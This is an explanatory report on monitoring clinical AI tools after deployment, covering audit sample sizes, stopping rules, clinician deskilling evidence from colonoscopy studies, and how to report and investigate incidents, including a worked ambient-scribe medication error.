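The chart rarely raises a false alarm, but it is slow to detect real problems. If the true rate doubles to 8%, the team has only a 28% chance in a given month of finding the 10 or more faulty notes that trigger a signal. It would wait 3.6 months for a signal on average, with a 14% chance of seeing none for six months. Reviewing a larger sample each month would shorten the wait.

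| Notes a month | Faulty notes needed for a signal | Chance of a signal each month if the rate doubles | Review time at ten minutes per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 28% | 17 hours |
| 200 | 17 | 43% | 33 hours |
| 300 | 23 | 61% | 50 hours |
| 400 | 28 | 79% | 67 hours |

Pooling three monthly samples of 100 notes gives a 61% chance of a signal, the same as a single sample of 300. Checking each month separately gives a 62% chance of at least one signal over the three months, but pooling causes fewer false alarms, about one in 400 quarters instead of one in 50.

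A better option for a small team is to keep the monthly limit and also investigate whenever two of any three consecutive months have at least 8 faulty notes. The added rule requires no extra reviewing. If the error rate doubles, the two rules together have a 75% chance of detecting the increase within three months. They produce a false alarm in about one of every 40 quarters.

A stricter reviewer can also raise the rate above the limit. Rescoring a few old notes every quarter will show whether the reviewers' standards have changed.

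### The radiologists' guidance

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), from the Royal College of Radiologists, is one of the few guides written for the departments that use these tools. It covers AI for medical images in radiology and cancer care, but not LLMs.

Each department should make one person responsible for monitoring and for reporting regularly to the clinical director. Clinicians work with medical physicists, engineers and IT staff. The hospital should also ask the manufacturer for figures such as processing times and failure rates.

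The department starts with a list of its AI tools. Since October 2024, UK regulations have required a register of software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation. The register must include the company, the product, its current version, the year the product was first installed and the year the current version was installed. The year isn't precise enough for an investigation, so the hospital should record the date of every update.

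The department then tracks whether people use the tool as intended, whether it processes every relevant image promptly and whether its findings are accurate. Where possible, auditors compare its output with pathology results or what eventually happened to the patient. The college also describes a simple audit that checks only the X-rays on which the AI flagged a collapsed lung. To also find cases the AI missed, departments need the college's fuller version, which searches the radiologists' reports for collapsed lungs and compares them with the AI's results.

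Under the guidance, each department decides how often to audit, how many cases to sample and what thresholds should trigger action, depending on the risk. A rise in disagreement between the AI and radiologists, or a fall in sensitivity, might lead to more sampling or a temporary suspension. In the college's example, disagreement about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, and the department reviews the affected cases. The example doesn't give the number of cases, which matters because the rise could easily be chance with 100 cases in each audit but would almost certainly be real with 1,000.

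Royal College of Radiologists guidance also gives two examples of why updates need special attention. At one breast screening site, an update to the mammography system tripled the share of women the AI flagged for recall, to nearly 50%. The AI hadn't changed, and the team fixed the problem by recalibrating the AI's alert threshold. In the other example, the old and new versions of a tool that measures lung nodules detected different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases. For about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was big enough to change their follow-up.

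### Automated monitoring in Leeds and Glasgow

A hospital can also use software to monitor the tool continuously. Newton's Tree, a company that helps hospitals run AI products, built a dashboard called the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS). Leeds Teaching Hospitals and NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde tried it with chest X-ray tools from two vendors, as part of an MHRA programme for testing how to regulate medical AI.

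According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, FAMOS tracks the quality of the images going into the AI, the pattern of its outputs, and how often staff agree with it. The chief executive of Newton's Tree argues in the company's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* that reports from clinicians often miss a slow decline in the AI's performance. This is plausible because a radiologist who sees a few dozen X-rays a day won't notice if the AI starts flagging slightly more of them.

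Because monitoring software counts every image, it can quickly detect a change in how often the AI flags them. According to the NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Enabling safe and rapid AI deployment at scale*, Leeds takes over 135,000 chest X-rays a year, or about 370 a day. If the AI usually flags 10% and this rises to 15%, a daily control chart has roughly an even chance of showing the change on the first day.

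The dashboard doesn't show whether the AI or the patients have changed, or which of the flagged X-rays the AI got wrong. Participants in a workshop on FAMOS, described in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* (2025), also warned that it could miss a decline in the AI's performance for one group of patients, because hospitals' demographic data are often incomplete.

Another approach is to compare the AI's results with those of other models. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a system that runs five other models on the same brain scan and warns the radiologist if their results differ from the main AI's on whether there is a bleed. The system doesn't need access to the vendor's code. As with LLM scorers, it will give no warning when all the models make the same mistake.

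### When clinicians stop checking

Some of the decline after rollout comes from changes in how clinicians use the tool. After seeing it give hundreds of good answers, they may check the next one less carefully, especially late in a shift.

The FAMOS project found a possible sign of this. Newton's Tree recruited four people at each site to read X-rays with the AI. Over time, the Glasgow readers agreed with it more and more, while agreement in Leeds stayed about the same. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. Three of the four in Leeds had over ten years' experience, and they all worked from nine to five.

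The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) attributes such over-reliance to factors like fatigue and time pressure. The study can't support that explanation, because the sites differed in both experience and working hours, and one of the eight readers could account for much of the difference. The results were also interim. More agreement with the AI isn't always bad, since trainees learning to read X-rays should agree more often with an AI that is usually right.

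A hospital can measure clinicians' checking more directly by calculating the share of the tool's errors they correct. If doctors correct 60% of the scribe's serious errors in morning clinics but only 30% in evening ones, the evening clinics need shorter patient lists or a second check. The time between draft and signature can also show when a doctor signed a note too quickly to have read it, such as a two-page note signed in ten seconds. Staff may see this as surveillance, so managers should first use the figures to fix workloads and give private feedback.

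### Does using AI make doctors worse without it?

Clinicians may also lose the skills they need to catch the tool's errors or to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

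*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021, then switched it on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before it arrived | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
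| Without AI, in the three months after | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| With AI, in the three months after | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it.

However, Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups of patients probably still differed after adjustment. The study also didn't record doctors' inspection times, which may have fallen as the centres got busier.

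The third row of the table fits either explanation. Budzyń and colleagues think trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them have got worse at working without it. But even with AI, detection was lower than before, which would also happen if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Later evidence is more reassuring. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving without AI, and the others showed no significant change, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The study took place at one centre, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the researchers included developers of the AI.

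A letter about the same study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection* (2026), reports that doctors found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But the study didn't assign patients at random, so the title's claim that AI "reduces" detection is too strong.

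*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but once it was removed, their adjusted rate was no better or worse than before they had it. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, so a modest loss of skill remains possible.

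The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Even a temporary loss could affect a patient whose colonoscopy falls on a day when the AI is down.

The tool may still help patients overall, even if clinicians lose some skill. In a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, adenoma detection rose by four points at veterans' hospitals that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that did not, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

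A hospital that wants to check whether its doctors lose skill after using the AI should start measuring their performance before rollout. Reliably detecting a fall in their detection rate from 28% to 22% takes about 800 colonoscopies without AI both before and after rollout, so only a large department or a group of hospitals could do it quickly. Switching the AI off on random days after rollout provides the unaided colonoscopies needed for the comparison and keeps doctors in practice.

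### Who may pause the tool

Any clinician can ignore a tool's output for their own patient, but pausing it for everyone needs a rule. Once the tool is in routine use, the hospital can base its stopping rules on the monthly audit:

| What happens | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 faulty notes in the monthly audit | Review another 200 notes within two weeks | Monitoring lead |
| 10 or more faulty notes, or two months out of three with at least 8 | Pause for the affected clinics or patients until someone finds the cause | Clinical Safety Officer |
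| The tool contributes to serious harm, or puts notes in the wrong patients' records | Pause everywhere immediately | Senior clinician on duty |

Participants in the FAMOS workshop also suggested a low threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention. They said that a threshold must leave enough time to prevent harm. The MHRA report gives a deviation of 5% as one example, which could mean a relative change or a change in percentage points. If the usual error rate is 4%, a relative increase of 5% would bring it to 4.2%, a change no hospital audit could detect, while an increase of 5 percentage points would bring it to 9%.

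Pausing a useful tool can also harm patients. In the silent trial example, the sepsis score could help staff find six patients sooner each week, so an unnecessary two-week pause would delay treatment for about 12 people. The threshold for pausing that tool should be higher than for a scribe, whose main benefit is saving time.

Pausing the tool for only some patients is often enough. In an illustrative case from the Royal College of Radiologists, an AI put urgent head scans at the top of the radiologist's list. It wasn't designed for children, and a child with a brain bleed waited several hours. The radiographer had noticed the bleed but assumed the AI would flag it. The department kept the tool for adults and moved every child's scan to the top of the list.

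The hospital also needs a written plan for working without the tool. If an AI scribe saves four minutes per patient, a clinic of 12 patients will run 48 minutes late without it, so the plan should list which appointments to move. Staff can practise by switching the tool off for one morning every few months. During a pause, technical staff can keep the tool running without showing clinicians its output, to test whether a fix works. Someone also has to check the outputs produced since the tool last passed an audit.

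### Is it worth the staff time?

For a trust that produces 100,000 scribe notes a year, monitoring takes about 30 hours a month: 17 for the audit, seven for the trigger search, about three for the extra sample of one patient group, and three for overrides and complaints. If the scribe saves two minutes per note, it saves about 278 hours a month, so monitoring takes about 11% of the time saved. A practice that produces 500 notes a month would save only 17 hours, and a 100-note audit would take just as long. Small practices should therefore share one audit with others that use the same version of the tool.

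The trust could review 400 notes in the month after each software update and 100 in other months. If its error rate doubles from 4% to 8%, about 333 more notes a month contain an error. Reviewing 100 notes a month, the trust would produce about 1,200 of these additional faulty notes before the chart gave a signal, compared with about 420 if it reviewed 400. But the larger audit takes another 50 hours a month, or 600 a year if done every month, and most of that time would be wasted if nothing had changed.

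## Reporting and investigating incidents

An audit measures how often a tool goes wrong, while an incident report describes one occasion when it did. An investigator can use a good report to work out why nobody caught the error and whether it has affected other patients.

### What to report

Staff should report any harm the tool may have contributed to. They should also report near misses, including wrong outputs that somebody caught in time, because the next person might not catch the same error. Incidents can also include missing outputs, such as a sepsis alert that never appeared, and the use of a tool on patients it wasn't meant for.

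Hospitals can't ask for a full report of every error. In the output review example, 5% of notes contained an error that could cause at least moderate harm, which is 5,000 notes a year at a trust that produces 100,000. At ten minutes per report, writing them all up would take 833 hours. If a doctor corrects an error before signing, it is enough for the scribe to have a button that saves the draft and the correction. Staff can then write full reports about errors in signed notes, errors that could have killed or permanently injured someone, and recurring faults.

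A near-miss report should also explain who caught the error and how. *Patient Safety in the Era of AI* (Adams, Austad and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety specialists, who used to study mainly adverse events, have moved towards also learning from success. If a ward pharmacist catches wrong doses because she compares every AI-drafted letter with the drug chart, other wards could adopt the same check.

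### What a report has to contain

Many incident reports contain too little detail to be useful. A 2024 review in *npj Digital Medicine* covered 429 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. The AI may have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25%), but another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. AI could therefore have contributed to up to 60% of the incidents.

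A useful report identifies the tool and its exact version, and includes the input, the output, what the user saw, what the user did next and what happened to the patient. The output and what the user saw can differ. In the Penda study, nobody could establish whether the clinician saw the tool's advice to give oxygen to an infant who died.

This evidence can disappear quickly, because an LLM may not repeat its answer and the vendor may update the model or delete the recording. The person who notices the problem should save the output immediately, and the hospital should ask the vendor the same day to preserve its logs. Staff have to remove the patient's details from the evidence before sending it to an outside database.

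### A scribe incident from report to remedy

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman takes apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, because her irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. On 2 March a skin specialist tells her to stop it two days before a small operation and restart it the day after. The hospital's ambient scribe writes "Apixaban: stop" in the list of medication changes and leaves out the instruction to restart it. The doctor signs the note that evening along with ten others, and the software sends it to her GP practice.

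The patient restarts apixaban as the doctor told her to. But the pharmacist at the GP practice has read the letter and taken the drug off her repeat prescription. When her tablets run out on 30 March, she assumes her GP has decided she no longer needs them, and on 14 April she has a stroke.

A pharmacist on the stroke ward can't find a reason for stopping apixaban, so she traces the decision to the letter and reports "anticoagulant stopped in error after clinic letter". She doesn't mention AI because nothing in the letter shows that an AI scribe drafted it. The hospital's safety team learns about the scribe only when it phones the clinic, and then completes the report.

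| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Ambient scribe, version 4.2, outpatient letter template |
| Input | Transcript, which includes "start it again the day after". The supplier deleted the recording after 14 days |
| Output | "Apixaban: stop" |
| What the user saw | The complete draft, with medication changes on the second screen |
| What the user did | Signed it unchanged, four hours after the consultation |
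| Outcome | Stroke, with lasting weakness in one arm |
| Did the tool contribute? | To the loss of the drug, yes. To the stroke, probably |

Drugs like apixaban prevent roughly two thirds of strokes in people with this condition, so the patient might have had a stroke even without the scribe's error. The team can act without settling that question, because the error put her at risk either way.

The transcript is correct, so the error is in the LLM's summary. If the transcript had been wrong, the team would have needed the recording to find out whether the doctor misspoke or the software transcribed her incorrectly. Keeping recordings for longer would help in such cases, but it would expose more private conversations if someone broke into the system. A reasonable compromise is to keep transcripts for 90 days and save a recording whenever someone reports a problem.

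The supplier runs the same transcript through version 4.2 another 20 times, and six of the summaries leave out the restart. The team then searches the past 90 days of transcripts and finds 180 consultations in which a doctor paused a medicine. The restart is missing from 27 of the notes, or 15% (95% confidence interval 10% to 20%). Six of those patients are still not taking a medicine they need, and staff phone them that day, so the search may prevent more harm than any other part of the investigation.

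### Looking beyond the last person to act

Investigators can use the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model, developed at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to look beyond an individual's error, such as a doctor not reading a note. The model treats care as a system of people, tasks, tools, the organisation and the physical surroundings. Investigators examine each part and how it affected the others. NHS England includes the model in the toolkit for its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which guides how NHS organisations in England investigate incidents.

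| Part of the system | What the investigators find | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| People | The doctor remembered mentioning the restart, so she didn't notice that it was missing. The patient thought her GP had stopped the drug | Patients leave with a written list of their medicines |
| Tasks | The doctor signed 11 notes in 14 minutes at the end of the day | Doctors sign each note before the next patient comes in |
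| Tools | The LLM turns pauses into stops, and medication changes are on the second screen | The supplier adds "pause until" with a date, and the doctor has to confirm each change |
| Organisation | When the scribe arrived, managers added two patients to every clinic | The clinic gives up one of the two extra appointments |
| Surroundings | Doctors sign notes in a shared office where the phone keeps ringing | Doctors sign in the consulting room |

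Managers expected the scribe to save time, so they added two appointments, which left the doctor signing notes hours later in a noisy office. Doctors would soon go back to signing in batches if the hospital asked them to sign each note immediately but kept both extra appointments.

The 27 faulty notes came from 16 doctors, so retraining one of them would have achieved little. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) argues that relying on a clinician to check the AI shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an AI tool flags a thyroid nodule as highly suspicious when the doctor thinks it is a harmless cyst. Agreeing with the tool could lead to unnecessary treatment, but overriding it means extra paperwork and leaves the doctor open to blame if the tool turns out to be right.

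The usual objection to systems investigations, that they let careless people off, can be valid if the investigators never ask what individuals did. A fair test is whether another competent doctor in the same position would probably have done the same, and in this example 15 others did. If one doctor had signed hundreds of notes without opening them, despite having enough time and several warnings, the hospital should deal with that separately, as a conduct matter.

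The hospital must also check that its remedy works. After the supplier's update, reviewers examine the next 120 notes in which a doctor paused a medicine and find the restart missing from two (1.7%, with an interval of roughly 0.2% to 6%). That is much lower than 15%, but two patients could still have lost a medicine they needed. The team therefore keeps the hazard open in its log, and a pharmacist checks a weekly list of paused medicines.

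### What US device reports show

In the United States, manufacturers have to tell the FDA when a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. They usually have 30 days. Hospitals have to report such deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, and anyone else can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

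Australian researchers found 266 reports in MAUDE about 25 devices that use machine learning, covering January 2015 to October 2021.

| What the report described | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard that could have caused harm in other circumstances | 175 | 66% |
| Actual harm | 43 | 16% |
| Disruption to care, or a fault with no consequences | 32 | 12% |
| A near miss | 11 | 4% |
| A complaint | 5 | 2% |

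Most of these reports contain little information about AI. Only 25 of the 266 (9%) were mainly about an error by the algorithm. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184, largely because of mechanical faults such as broken parts or an arm that moved unexpectedly. Of the 43 cases of harm, 23 were extra exposure to X-rays, usually because staff had to repeat a scan. The study also ended before LLM tools became common.

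The researchers separated problems with the device from problems with its use, such as wrong settings or using it for something it wasn't designed to do.

| | Reports | Reports of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Device problems | 248 | 33 (13%) |
| Use problems | 18 | 10 (56%) |

Reports of use problems were 4.2 times as likely to involve harm as reports of device problems (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The mammography machine doesn't explain the difference, because when its reports were left out, about 11% or 12% of device problems and more than half of use problems involved harm.

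Harmless device problems are probably reported more often than harmless use problems, so the finding doesn't establish that a use problem is four times as dangerous as a device problem. When a scanner breaks, somebody calls the manufacturer, who may have to file a report even if nobody was hurt. A nurse who enters the wrong setting and corrects it a moment later has little reason to tell anyone. If most harmless use problems go unreported, the 56% is far too high. The finding does show that use problems can cause serious harm, so an investigation that examines only the software will miss some of the causes.

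Which of the two categories an incident falls into also depends on who classifies it. Five reports involved people who were having a heart attack while a home heart monitor showed their rhythm as normal, and one of them delayed going to hospital. The manufacturer attributed these events to use error because it had stated in the labelling that the device couldn't detect heart attacks. But someone with chest pain who sees the word "normal" will naturally feel reassured, so a safer design would display a warning at that moment.

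Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports (91%), so most of the accounts come from companies with an interest in whether their products are blamed. Voluntary reports, by contrast, can be hard to verify. One anonymous reporter blamed insulin-dosing software for a death but gave no details of the case, and the manufacturer couldn't confirm the report.

### ECRI's reporting network and survey

ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates problems with medical technology, extended its Problem Reporting Network to AI in August 2026. The network has run since 1972 and is free and confidential. Clinicians and hospitals can now use it to report suspected AI errors, including errors that didn't reach a patient. ECRI assesses and investigates each report, shares its findings with the sender, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators about serious risks. It also asks hospitals to keep using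 the reporting channels the law requires.

The feedback is valuable because people are more likely to report a second problem if their first report produced a result. ECRI's investigators can also ask about a missing version number, which a researcher reading an old database entry can't do.

ECRI announced the change along with a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Respondents were asked whether, in the past year, they had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading.

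| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes | 31% |
| No | 34% |
| Unsure | 35% |

Separately, 9% reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The 35% who were unsure were answering the first question, whether they had seen a wrong output. Their uncertainty is perhaps the most useful result, because their job is to know about safety problems. If all of them had seen a wrong output, the true share would be 66%.

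The survey measures how many respondents knew of an error, not how often AI makes one, so a respondent who knew of one error counts the same as one who knew of 50. For the same reason, dividing 9 by 31 does not show that 29% of AI errors reach patients. If the 9% refers to all 124 respondents, it represents about 11 people, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 5% to 15%. That interval assumes a random sample, but people who had seen an AI error may have been more willing to answer.

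Respondents encountered ambient scribes most often (37%), followed by decision support built into the record system and LLM assistants (31% each). Many scribes aren't medical devices, so a database of medical device reports like MAUDE may miss errors in the tools hospital staff see most.

### Why the number of reports isn't an error rate

An error becomes a report only if somebody notices it and then takes the trouble to report it. The expected number of reports is

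reports = *N* × *p* × *d* × *r*

where *N* is the number of times people used the tool, *p* is the share of uses with an error, *d* is the share of errors that somebody notices, and *r* is the share of those that somebody reports. A national database usually contains only the result, so nobody can work backwards to *p*.

Two invented hospitals show how badly this can mislead.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
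|---|---|---|
| Scribe notes a year (*N*) | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Notes with a serious error (*p*) | 4%, or 800 | 2%, or 2,000 |
| Errors somebody notices (*d*) | 10%, or 80 | 30%, or 600 |
| Noticed errors somebody reports (*r*) | 10%, or 8 | 30%, or 180 |
| Reports per 10,000 notes | 4 | 18 |

Hospital B submits more than 22 times as many reports, although its scribe makes errors half as often. Even after dividing by the number of notes, B still appears 4.5 times as bad. A regulator who ranked hospitals by their reports would investigate B, the safer hospital, and encourage both hospitals to report less.

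Trends can mislead in the same way. If a training day at hospital B raises *r*, the share of errors reported, from 30% to 45%, reports rise from 180 to 270 without any change in the scribe. If staff then become complacent and notice only 10% of errors, reports fall to 60 or fewer, which a manager may mistake for an improvement. A random audit is a more reliable way to tell whether the scribe has changed, since it also finds errors that nobody reported.

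Published claims about AI devices often cite incident reports without the number of times the device was used. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI Adverse Event Problem Nobody Is Talking About* discusses malfunctions and injuries involving TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, and suggests that trends in FDA data support a Reuters investigation of them. A cluster of similar injuries is a good reason to investigate a device. But without the number of operations, a rise in reports can't show that operations have become more dangerous, because surgeons may be using the device more.

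The article also cites research finding that 43% of 182 recalls, involving 60 AI devices, came within a year of authorisation, and treats this as a sign of systemic failure in testing before sale. Testing may well be inadequate, but many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall, which raises the share of early recalls. A fairer measure would be how many of the devices authorised in a given year were recalled within 12 months of authorisation.

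Incident reports are much better at revealing unknown hazards than at measuring how common they are. One detailed report exposed the fault with paused medicines, but the hospital had to check 180 notes to estimate how often it occurred.

### Where to send a report

The first report goes to the hospital's own system, because local staff can correct the record and pause the tool. The hospital should also tell the vendor, who may know whether other customers have had the same problem and is the only one who can fix the software.

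The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It encourages hospitals to report AI safety events voluntarily and confidentially to independent bodies, such as the patient safety organisations that collect reports under federal legal protection. It also recommends blinding reports so that they don't identify those involved. Blinding should make hospitals more willing to report, but it can make it impossible to ask them follow-up questions. Blinded reports should still include the product and version, since these matter most to other users.

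In the UK, clinicians and patients can report problems with medicines and medical devices through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. The scheme already covers AI tools that are medical devices, but Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that many clinicians don't know this. The law firm was summarising responses to a call for evidence by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up to advise the government. Respondents widely supported a central reporting system. They also complained of under-reporting and inconsistent reports, according to HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026).

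The scribe in the apixaban example isn't a medical device under current MHRA guidance, so the Yellow Card scheme is a poor route for this report. The hospital can instead record the incident in NHS England's national system, Learn from Patient Safety Events, and name the scribe and version in the description. It should also warn the GP practice, which may have received other letters with the same error.

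Some incidents need an investigator from outside the hospital, because the evidence is spread among the vendor, the hospital and other organisations. In England, the national investigations body HSSIB can examine all of these organisations, and it aims to find lessons rather than decide who is liable. In September, HSSIB announced in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that it had recently launched an investigation into ambient voice technology in hospitals. Its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, called the technology a good example of AI advancing before people fully understand its effects on patient safety.

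HSSIB chooses a small number of subjects of national importance, so it won't investigate most incidents. Hospitals should therefore agree with their vendors in advance who will hand over which evidence, and how quickly. Without an agreement, a vendor that fears a lawsuit could refuse to release logs the hospital needs.

### What the National Commission recommended

The commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government accepted them on 6 October and set out its next steps in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Several would affect how hospitals report and investigate incidents.

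| Subject | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Improve the Yellow Card scheme, require more regular performance reports, and give manufacturers a way to report declining performance and new risks |
| Traceability | Make it possible to identify AI devices, including their versions, once they are in use |
| Human factors | Have the MHRA advise manufacturers on considering users during development, design and testing |
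| Staged authorisation | Let well-prepared healthcare providers use some devices early, with extra risk controls, while they gather evidence for full authorisation |
| Shared responsibility | Give manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators distinct duties |

*MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) quotes the traceability recommendation, which would solve one of the simplest problems with incident reports. If the software stamped its name and version on every output, a pharmacist on another ward could report both without knowing which clinic used which tool. Reporting declining performance would also help, because a vendor could warn hospitals before anyone was harmed. According to HTN, the commission wants fines for manufacturers that break the law.

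Staged authorisation depends on good reporting. Suppose a few hospitals use a new device 10,000 times and report no serious harm. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, but only if staff notice and report every case. If they report a fraction *f* of the cases, the limit becomes

3/(*n* × *f*)

If the device is used 10,000 times and one case in ten is reported, it could seriously harm as many as 30 patients in every 10,000. Hospitals in the first stage should therefore check what happened to every patient, or at least to a large random sample, rather than wait for reports.

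The commission's model of shared responsibility is meant to ensure that frontline staff aren't "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", as quoted by HTN. The commission also wants patients to be able to get redress if AI-assisted care falls below a reasonable standard. Browne Jacobson reports that in each group that answered the call for evidence, between 77% and 88% of respondents thought the existing legal framework was inadequate or had significant gaps.

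Sharing responsibility creates a risk that each party will assume another is dealing with the problem. In the apixaban example, the supplier has to change the summary, the hospital has to change the clinic, and the GP practice has to query unexplained stops. Each task needs a named person and a deadline.

The government has accepted the recommendations but still has to put them into practice. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that it has committed to exploring staged authorisation, but not yet to offering it. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices. It also opened a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing how to regulate medical AI, to study monitoring devices after rollout. A consultation on which AI products count as devices, and how to classify them, is due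 in 2027.

### Mandatory or voluntary reporting?

The argument for mandatory reporting is that voluntary schemes miss too many incidents. Only 14 of the 266 US reports came from people who had no duty to report. A company has reasons to keep quiet about a dangerous product, and a hospital may fear bad publicity. A legal duty with penalties gives both a stronger reason to report, and a standard form makes reports more likely to include the AI's version and output.

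But a duty to report can't make people notice errors. If hospital B's staff reported every error they noticed, the number of reports would rise from 180 to 600, and the other 1,400 would remain unnoticed. Mandatory schemes also need a threshold, usually death, serious injury or a dangerous malfunction, so they tend to leave out near misses, which hospitals can learn from without anyone getting hurt. Lowering the threshold would overwhelm the regulator with reports and encourage staff to write as little as possible on each form.

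Fear of punishment is an even bigger problem. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026) ranks poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth among the year's patient safety concerns, and a culture of blame eighth. The two are related, because a doctor who expects a disciplinary hearing for signing a faulty note has a strong reason not to report it. Only people who were there can describe the circumstances, such as a warning that appeared on the second screen or a phone that kept ringing, and no regulation can force them to volunteer those details.

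A mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting is probably best. Vendors should have to report serious harm, dangerous malfunctions and any marked fall in performance, whether or not their product is legally a medical device. Hospitals should have to report deaths and serious injuries in which AI may have played a part. Individual clinicians should be able to report near misses voluntarily and in confidence, with a promise that the hospital won't punish them for an honest mistake. Patients also need a way to report problems, since the woman who took apixaban was the first person who could have noticed that something was wrong.
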